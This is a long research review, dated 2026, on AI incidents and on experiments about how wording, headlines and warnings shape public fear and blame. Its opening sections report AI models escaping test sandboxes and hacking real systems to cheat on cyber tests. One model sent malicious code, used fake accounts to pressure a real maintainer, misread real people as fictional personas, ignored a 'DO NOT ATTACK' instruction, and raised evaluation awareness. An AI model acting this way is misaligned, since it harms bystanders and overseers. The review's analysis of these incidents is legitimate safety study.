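On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, described this as the first publicly known incident of its kind and a shift "from theory to reality".

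Nine days later Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it later found a fourth from January. In all four, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

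AISI's incident is harder to explain as a mistaken connection. In late July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the 10 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer did not accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the incident as serious.

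People arranged much of this too. AISI deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes that acknowledgment alongside Anthropic's description of the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI also asked people to read the incident "with caution and nuance", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

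In the blackmail test, Anthropic invented Kyle Johnson, his affair and the five o'clock deadline. In AISI's test, the testers arranged the opportunity but did not choose the victim. The model found the maintainer, a real person whom AISI had not written into the challenge, and treated that person as part of the exercise.

### Did the model think it was a game?

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", characters that the testers had invented. If it had good reason to think so, the episode would mostly show that the test was carelessly designed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi had earlier co-written one of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, in this case for calling a model's omission "spontaneous deception".

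The researchers replayed the incident with changed information. Agents that work for a long time periodically replace their record of past work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model carry on with its task while another program faked the internet's responses so that nobody could come to harm. Separately, they asked the model directly whether attacking would hurt a real person.

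After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers also noted that an instruction in a summary may carry less weight than one from the user. Still, the result bears directly on the claim that people can simply tell such models what to do.

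Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer fictional. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of notes for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should have pointed in both directions. They called this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes that the model's chosen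 approach is acceptable. Summerfield and colleagues might object to the term, but Järviniemi and colleagues had the controlled comparisons that the 2025 critique asked for.

News coverage was less careful. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) suggests a machine that weighed its victims' suffering and attacked anyway. In the replays where models attacked, they explicitly considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Attacking without considering harm is also alarming, but it is closer to recklessness than cruelty.

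In this incident, the model was trying to solve the puzzle its testers had set, as OpenAI's models were when they broke out of their test environment. The incident doesn't show that the model had a secret plan. Summerfield and colleagues noted that the chimpanzee Nim's frantic signing for treats resembled what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. The comparison still applies in 2026, except that Nim's signing, unlike the models' behavior, didn't put strangers at risk.

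The investigation also made well-behaved models harder to judge, since a good result might come from a model that had spotted the test. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Anthropic models, but the researchers suspected that this was partly because it more often wrote that somebody might be testing its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for the results to mean much. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation is simulated, since Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about a real person.

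### The September 2026 warnings

By the end of the summer, the argument had spread beyond laboratories. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and linked his warning to the escapes from test environments.

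Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly within a day that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Coxon told Axios on 9 September, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Anthropic published its assessment of the four incidents the same day. Coxon had given up his equity in Anthropic to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

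Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, then warned that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Altman attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China. By 27 September the coverage had turned to what the companies stood to gain, the subject of ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

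Coxon's posts contained no demonstration that could have been staged. Coxon asked the public to trust an insider's judgement, and the incidents made that judgement easier to believe. But AISI and Anthropic did not publish their detailed investigations of the Mythos 5 case until 23 October, more than six weeks later, so people polled about AI in September had only the early reports.

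## Does making AI look or sound human make people more afraid?

Many researchers think that describing AI in human terms, as in a headline claiming that an AI "showed no mercy", misleads people. In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced a plan to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" because the public might assume that the technology can do more than it can. Francis Hunger, who has proposed replacing the field's vocabulary altogether, argues that humanlike wording fuels hype and hides AI's harms. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) recounts both objections. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case to lawmakers. It objects to headlines in which AI systems "lie", "scheme" or "want" things, and warns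 that such terms feed a belief that AI is beyond human control.

The critics predict opposite effects. Hearing that a chatbot "understands" them may lead people to trust it too much and fear it too little, while hearing that an AI "schemes" may lead them to imagine a machine with plans of its own and fear it too much. Both could happen, depending on the words or the people. But as Hou and colleagues point out, critics have mostly assumed that the wording changes what people think, and few have tested whether it does.

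### Changing only the words

Hou and colleagues ran the fullest test of this question between January and May 2026. They recruited Americans with no training in computer science or AI, collected 900 responses and kept the 815 from people who passed the reading test. Each participant read one of five packets, each containing seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Two packets explained the large language models behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems, which pick what people see on Netflix or Amazon. For each subject, the researchers edited the same articles into two versions, one describing the AI in humanlike terms and one describing it plainly. The fifth packet contained warnings about AI.

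To make a passage plainer, the researchers replaced verbs that suggest a mind and rewrote sentences so that people used the AI, instead of the AI acting by itself. Both chatbot packets include the alarming fact that nobody fully understands the technology, but the humanlike packet refers to "how they think and make the decisions they do" and the plain packet to "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five subjects:

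- who is responsible when AI causes harm
- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace human workers, such as doctors and teachers
- how far testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society

Some topics had several parts, so the researchers measured thirteen outcomes. They used Bayes factors to compare how much the humanlike and plain groups' answers had changed, counting a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong.

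With the two subjects combined, the data favoured "no effect" on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. For loss of control the Bayes factor was 7.1, meaning the answers were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as under the rival hypothesis. The result for the thirteenth outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

The result for chatbots alone is less clear. Worry about losing control fell in both chatbot groups, but it fell by about 0.12 points less on a five-point scale among readers of the humanlike packet. Among readers of the recommendation packets, the difference was 0.06 points in the other direction. Both gaps could be due to chance, but the Bayes factor for chatbots and loss of control was only 1.9, too weak to settle whether the humanlike packet made a difference.

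Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues treated one-eighth of the scale as a small but meaningful effect. When they halved this, the evidence for "no effect" weakened, because a tiny effect is harder to tell apart from none. The chatbot figure for loss of control fell from 1.9 to 1.1. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that one sitting with humanlike prose changes opinions much, but weaker reason to doubt a small change.

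### What the warnings did

Ninety-seven readers received the warning packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained unedited excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers, and Anthropic's report on its blackmail tests. Those tests were staged, but the readers had a full account of them and had to answer a question about what kind of experiment they were.

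After reading, they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). Their expectations about AI replacing human work barely changed. The test for a change in fear of losing control was inconclusive.

Those figures compare the same 97 people before and after reading, with no control group, and people's answers can shift just because they are asked twice or the questions are worded differently. The other four groups also answered twice, so their average changes offer a rough check. In this table, a positive number means more fear of losing control, more faith in testing or a better opinion of AI's effect on society.

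| Packet | Readers | Fear of losing control | Faith in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, humanlike | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Chatbots, plain | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendations, humanlike | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendations, plain | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The warned group's opinion of AI's effect on society fell while the other groups' rose slightly, leaving a gap of about half a point on a five-point scale. The gap for safety testing is about as large, and asking people twice can't explain either result.

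In the column on losing control, fear fell in every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, probably because the questions changed. Before the reading, participants considered statements that were fairly easy to agree with, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they considered statements that were harder to agree with, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement dropped least among the people who had read the warnings. Compared with the other packets, the warnings may well have raised fear of losing control by somewhere between 0.15 and 0.6 points. Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison, and the test they did run could easily have missed the effect because the harder questions lowered scores.

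The same column shows that the subject of the articles mattered more than their wording. People who read about recommendation systems became far less worried about losing control than people who read about chatbots, whichever wording they read.

Participants also wrote descriptions of a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, and an AI model counted the humanlike phrases they used. The paper reports "strong evidence" that the group given the warning packet used more of these phrases afterwards, with a Bayes factor of 2.671. By the paper's own thresholds, that is weak evidence, and the same passage calls a factor of 2.893 weak. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch, but the appendix tables leave out the writing task, so readers can't confirm this. Until the researchers clarify the figure, the claim that frightening articles make people write about AI in more humanlike terms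 is only tentative.

### Does a humanlike AI seem more trustworthy?

Humanlike wording might reduce fear if it made people trust AI more. Inie and colleagues tested trust with 954 people and sixteen invented products, such as a legal adviser and a skin-diagnosis app. They paired the products, described one in each pair in humanlike terms and the other in plain terms, and asked which people would trust more. When participants imagined themselves as the user, they chose the humanlike description 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. One of the researchers, Emily Bender, is a well-known critic of humanlike language about AI, so the team had no apparent motive to play down its effects.

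The kind of product mattered more than the wording. People leaned towards the humanlike versions of the recommendation systems and personal assistants, and this preference mostly held for the same products when a second study used a different type of humanlike language. In written comments, many participants said they distrusted both options and had picked the one that could do less damage. A forced choice hides this distrust, so the 51% figure shows that wording didn't favour one product over another, but it doesn't measure how much people trusted either.

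People might respond more strongly to a humanlike chatbot than to a description of one. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask an AI adviser how to invest their savings. They randomly varied its picture (a computer or a human photo), its name ("bot#156" or "David") and its manner (machinelike or friendly). Participants rated how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its recommendation was. The researchers concluded that seeming more human lowers perceived risk by raising trust.

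The randomised part of the experiment doesn't show this. The friendly manner made the adviser seem slightly more human (4.0 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale), the photo had a slightly smaller effect, and the name had none. None of the designs detectably changed trust. The conclusion instead rests on a correlation between how human people found the adviser and how much they trusted it, which could arise because people who like chatbots rate them highly on both.

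Overall, people perceived slightly more risk from advisers that seemed more human, about 0.08 points more for each extra point of humanlikeness. Each point of humanlikeness went with 0.218 points more trust in the adviser's competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk, which multiplies to a reduction of 0.07 points. But among people with equal trust, each point of humanlikeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. The reduction through trust was strongest among people who knew little about finance, who are also the people most likely to need protection from a persuasive chatbot.

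The risk in this experiment was also losing money on an investment. Someone might happily follow David's advice on index funds and still believe that AI could escape human control, so the experiment provides little evidence about fear of a takeover.

### Robots on video

Experiments with robots are closer to the public shows and have produced clearer signs of fear. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as machines that could only obey. The first group saw robots in general as more of a threat to jobs, safety and resources, and to human identity. These viewers also had more negative attitudes towards robots and opposed robotics research more. The practical threats often explained more of the opposition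 than the threat to identity did.

This experiment is relevant to staging because it varied what viewers believed about who controlled the robots. At Tesla's 2024 party, staff oversaw many of the Optimus robots' conversations. A guest who didn't realize this would have been closer to the viewers who believed the robots were autonomous. If the result carries over, hiding the operators made the robots seem more threatening than disclosing them would have. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Złotowski and colleagues combined autonomy with the ability to disobey. Tesla suggested only autonomy, and a robot that folds laundry unaided is much less worrying than one that can refuse to stop.

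*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* also suggests that a robot's abilities affect how threatening it seems. In its experiment, participants watched mock interviews with a very humanlike robot or a less humanlike one, and a narrator said that the robot either had various mental and physical abilities or surpassed people at them. The very humanlike robot seemed threatening only when the narrator said it surpassed people.

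Other researchers have studied whether robots disturb people by blurring the boundary between humans and machines. In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021) ran three online studies with 55, 60 and 67 students. Each student rated pictures of twelve robots, which included plainly mechanical ones, humanoids with a head and limbs but no skin or hair, and androids that could pass for people. The students rated how human each robot looked, how much it made them question the difference between robots and humans, and whether it might damage people or human identity. Robots that blurred the boundary more seemed more damaging, and this blurring accounted for the differences in perceived damage between the three types.

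The students' beliefs about the robots' minds predicted how damaging they thought the robots were less reliably. When they credited a robot with agency, such as self-control or thought, they tended to see it as more damaging, but the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 and several could have been due to chance. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the answers. The participants were mostly women of about nineteen, and because they rated every robot, they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. One of the statements they rated was that a robot could "damage relations between people", which is very different from fearing that robots will seize power.

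People's beliefs about a machine can affect how eerie it seems, even when its appearance stays the same. In a 2017 study by Stein and Ohler, which Müller and colleagues summarise, people watched two digital characters having an emotional exchange. Some were told that humans controlled the characters, others that computers did, and the researchers also varied whether the exchange was scripted. The characters seemed eeriest to people who thought they were autonomous AI. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing staging, and it suggests that telling viewers a performance is scripted makes it less unsettling.

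*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with faces. Participants saw photographs of humans, and some were told that the person was an advanced robot. They were less comfortable interacting with the supposed robot than with the human, but preferred it to today's imperfect humanoids. Across six experiments, people also tended to deny that perfectly humanlike robots had qualities such as consciousness or a soul. So a lifelike body doesn't necessarily persuade an audience that a robot has a mind.

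Most people see these robots in video clips, which may not make much difference to how afraid they are. *Does the Goal Matter?* found no detectable difference in perceived threat between a robot in the room and the same robot on video, though the physical robot seemed more human and more likeable.

### Why words, interfaces and bodies may differ

Describing AI in human terms has so little effect partly because people are used to it. About 89% of the participants in the Hou experiment had already used a chatbot, and most people have heard computers described as "thinking" for years. Someone who has seen a chatbot make mistakes has better evidence of its abilities than an article's wording provides.

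A chatbot's manner seems to affect how warm it appears. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reports six studies with 1,128 people in China that compared written descriptions, imagined partners and robot pictures. Describing an AI colleague in humanlike terms, such as by calling it Archie instead of HAP, made it seem warmer by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, but no more competent. People were more willing to work with it in only one of the two studies that used written descriptions.

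Robot pictures had a different effect. People judged the more humanlike robots less competent, but on average were no more or less willing to work with them. Those who felt that such machines threatened human uniqueness reacted worse to the humanlike ones. Yan asked about that threat last, so the reaction could have caused the feeling instead of the reverse. The studies also differed in too many ways to tell whether words or pictures have a larger effect, and nobody seems to have tested wording, interface and body together using the same question about fear.

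The most plausible explanation for the overall pattern is that people respond to what they learn a machine can do. In the robot experiments that raised fear most clearly, viewers heard that a machine could disobey or outperform them. The warning packet described an AI threatening an executive. Writing that an AI "thinks" rather than "processes" adds no such information. This explanation is an inference from studies with different samples and questions. The android pictures also don't fit it well, because the students learned nothing about what those robots could do.

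Critics may see humanlike wording as frightening because news stories usually combine the wording with a claim that can be alarming on its own. The headline "AI lies to avoid being shut down" uses a humanlike verb, but it also reports an event that readers would probably still find alarming if the headline said that a model "produced false statements". Hou and colleagues deliberately separated the wording from the claim. Other experiments test how takeover headlines affect readers.

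### Who gets the blame?

Brookings's other argument, about accountability, is stronger. Saying that "AI makes a decision" in a law or a news report can hide the people who chose the training data, set the thresholds and deployed the system. An audience may then blame the machine instead of the company. Some companies have already argued that they aren't legally responsible for what their AI tells people.

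Hou and colleagues found no sign of this shift in blame. Their participants ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system in six short scenarios before the reading and six after it. On average, they held the user most responsible and the AI least. The humanlike packets did not change that, and the Bayes factors favouring no effect were 6.7 for the user, 6.4 for the developer and 7.3 for the AI. The warning packet didn't shift blame away from developers either. But a ranking shows only the order, which would stay the same if people blamed all three parties less.

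That study also put its humanlike wording in the articles and worded the scenarios about harm neutrally. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a fairer test of the argument, which varied the description of the harm itself. 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version the chatbot "made an error", and in the other it was a tool that the company had designed. Students with little experience of AI blamed the chatbot more after reading the first version.

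The researchers also concluded that this wording reduces blame for the company, and called it dangerous. The evidence for a reduction is thin. On a 100-point scale, the company's average blame was 72 when the chatbot was the actor and 69 when it was a tool, a slight difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The predicted reduction (p = 0.036) appears only in a statistical model that lets the effect of the wording vary with people's experience of AI. The ratings were unevenly spread, so the averages are a crude guide, but a shift of blame large enough to worry a regulator ought to be easier to see.

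Describing AI as humanlike may sometimes shift responsibility from its users towards its developers, the opposite of what the critics fear for AI companies. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), prompted by the sale of an AI-generated portrait for $432,500, described an art-making AI either as a tool or as an artist in its own right. When it was described as an artist, people assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who used it. The technologist's share also rose when people divided up a fine or a prize.

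People also seem able to blame an AI while still holding its developer responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when the AI played the leading part in causing harm. Adding a developer to the scenario lowered the human user's rating and left the AI's largely unchanged. The developer's rating was the same whether the company had ignored its safety tests for profit or never run them. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants assigned AI assistants some responsibility even though most described the assistants as tools.

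None of these experiments tests the legal part of the Brookings argument, which doesn't depend on whether humanlike words frighten people. A badly drafted law could make it hard to establish who has to test a system or pay for its mistakes, even if every voter blames the company. Brookings recommends that statutes name the parties. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a rule would specify which contractor runs a face-matching program, which developer trained it, and what thresholds apply.

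## Do headlines about AI takeover raise concern or hide other harms?

Critics who hold the distraction hypothesis think AI takeover stories take news space from coverage of harms that AI already causes. They think readers, politicians and funders end up worrying about rebellious machines when they should be worrying about biased software.

### Who holds the distraction hypothesis

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing issues. This worry grew much stronger in 2023, after the extinction statement. A *Nature* editorial that year, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged readers to focus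 on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". They saw the frightening stories and the marketing as having the same origin, and complained that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics and is itself full of hype.

Britain's House of Lords did not rule out an AI catastrophe, but it called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

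A more recent version of this complaint concerns blame. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026), written for American advocacy groups, describes a "techno-dystopia" storyline in which AI is an autonomous force that threatens humanity, jobs and social life. The institute thinks this storyline hides the people who build AI and benefit from it. Since the storyline includes jobs, the complaint is mainly that any story about an unstoppable machine lets its owners avoid blame, and less that a distant danger draws attention away from a present one. The institute drew on research with 8,255 Americans, described in its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), but designed that research to find messages that work for advocates.

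The hypothesis contains one claim about what individuals worry about and another about what institutions do. Researchers have tested the first much better.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and nobody took part twice.

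The researchers randomly assigned each person to see five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as discrimination, five about AI's benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short opening text. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences between groups would reflect what the headlines reported, not how sensational the wording was.

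Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. A "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. From May, separate questions covered each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact. The table shows the difference in ratings between the group that saw takeover headlines and the group that saw none. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

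| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
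| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The takeover headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but the consistent gain was on the capability question. Readers may have come to expect a catastrophe, or only to think that AI could produce one. The June result on the ten-point scale is also weaker, and about half as large relative to the length of the scale.

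Six of the seven differences for present harms are positive, the opposite of what we would expect if takeover headlines distracted people from those harms. Only the February difference is clearly distinguishable from chance, and reading anything about AI might have produced it, since the comparison group read nothing.

The May result is the exception. People who saw takeover headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. Defenders of the distraction hypothesis can fairly cite this result. But Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June with more people, and those results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. The June sample was entirely American, so a distraction effect confined to Britain remains possible, although there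 is no obvious reason to expect one.

Present harms also remained the bigger concern whichever headlines people saw. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. Whether that is right depends on what "worried" means, because respondents rated present harms as more likely than existential ones but about as serious. Biased software already exists and an AI takeover doesn't, so someone very worried about extinction could give the same ratings.

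### Editors, lawmakers and funders

A survey respondent can rate both AI takeover and other AI harms nine out of ten, but front-page space, committee time and foundation money are limited, and most critics worry that takeover will crowd out other harms there. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in February and May, which force people to choose, but their published article concentrates on the ratings. Even a perfect ranking question would not show how editors pick stories or how legislators spend their time.

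The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) comes to a similar view. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple individual-level version of the hypothesis, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms.

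*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. It considers whether politicians really focus on future AI, whether talk of existential risk caused that focus, and whether such a focus could take anything away from present problems. It concludes that these claims are largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and in some cases has grown. This is reasonable evidence against the crudest version of the argument, in which attention to present harms collapses. It is weaker evidence against a more modest version, in which that attention grew but would have grown faster without the talk of extinction, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the extinction statement had never appeared.

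Both sides can cite government action that followed the 2023 extinction statement. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed five months later, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI Safety Summit, which opened two days after the order, concentrated on extreme risks. Its organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to handling issues such as bias. This may have been a sensible division of labour, but it could also be the neglect of other harms that critics feared.

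Among institutions, the news media are the easiest to measure. Allaham and colleagues counted 47,731 negative effects of AI in 16,312 articles, and existential risk ranked low. This shows that takeover stories had not come to dominate the news by October 2024, when the sample ends. But the ranking pools almost three years of articles, so it can't show whether coverage of bias dipped in the weeks when extinction was in the headlines. The best evidence that takeover fears draw institutions away from other harms would be a particular hearing, grant or investigation that was passed over because of those fears.

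### Alarming and hopeful frames

The headline experiments measured beliefs about specific harms. Other researchers have asked whether alarming coverage changes how people feel about AI as a whole, and early work found little effect. In a 2018 thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev gave students articles that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, or as both. The article with both frames produced stronger positive emotions, but the frames otherwise had no discernible effect on how the students felt.

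Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran a similar experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and some read neither. Participants also saw pictures of Siri and an Amazon Echo, of two friendly household robots, or of the villains Skynet and Ultron, or they saw no pictures.

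On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the alarming one and 2.50 among those who read neither. The hopeful and alarming groups differed by a statistically reliable but small 0.17 standard deviations, and neither differed detectably from the third group. The pictures alone had no detectable effect.

Pictures and text worked together. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron beside the sentence about the end of humanity. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and the Echo beside the hopeful sentence. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that matching pictures help people interpret a message about an unfamiliar subject. The half-point gap probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each. Even if the pictures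 and text had no effect, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 0.3 points between those two groups.

A one-sentence treatment is weak, as the researchers acknowledged. Longer articles should have more effect, though length doesn't guarantee it. The several pages of warnings that Hou and colleagues handed out did make readers' view of AI noticeably more negative.

In August 2025, 862 Germans read a news-style article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. For *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) wrote one version that stressed the benefits and one that stressed uncertainty, harm and accountability. They also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neutral terms. Their abstract reports that the benefits version increased trust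 in AI, but the main estimate, 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, applies only to people who read the neutral description. The benefits version added about 0.03 points for those who read that the chatbot was empathetic and subtracted about 0.05 for those who read that it was precise. Averaged over the three descriptions, the increase is roughly 0.14 points.

In the same experiment, neither fear nor hope explained the difference in trust. People's existing attitudes toward AI, and their knowledge and use of it, mattered far more. Each extra point on an index combining the three was associated with 0.76 points more trust.

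Most of these frames concerned everyday risks, as do the other recent experiments. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's environmental impact positively or negatively to 2,142 Americans. The framing changed what participants believed, and it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) found that messages about scientific consensus on AI's benefits raised hope. In the factory-robot experiment, *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the researchers detected no difference in how interesting readers found the alarming and cheerful versions of an article.

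### Headlines against arguments

A headline gives readers a conclusion and almost no reasons. If people respond to reasons, a long argument should change their views more than five headlines would.

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote arguing that advanced AI would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that chatbots trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Attendees answered the same survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*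 (2026).

About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the two surveys for 89 of them. The surveys asked for the chance that AI will cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies go on developing AI largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that was a move of only one range, because people chose among seven broad ranges.

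| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
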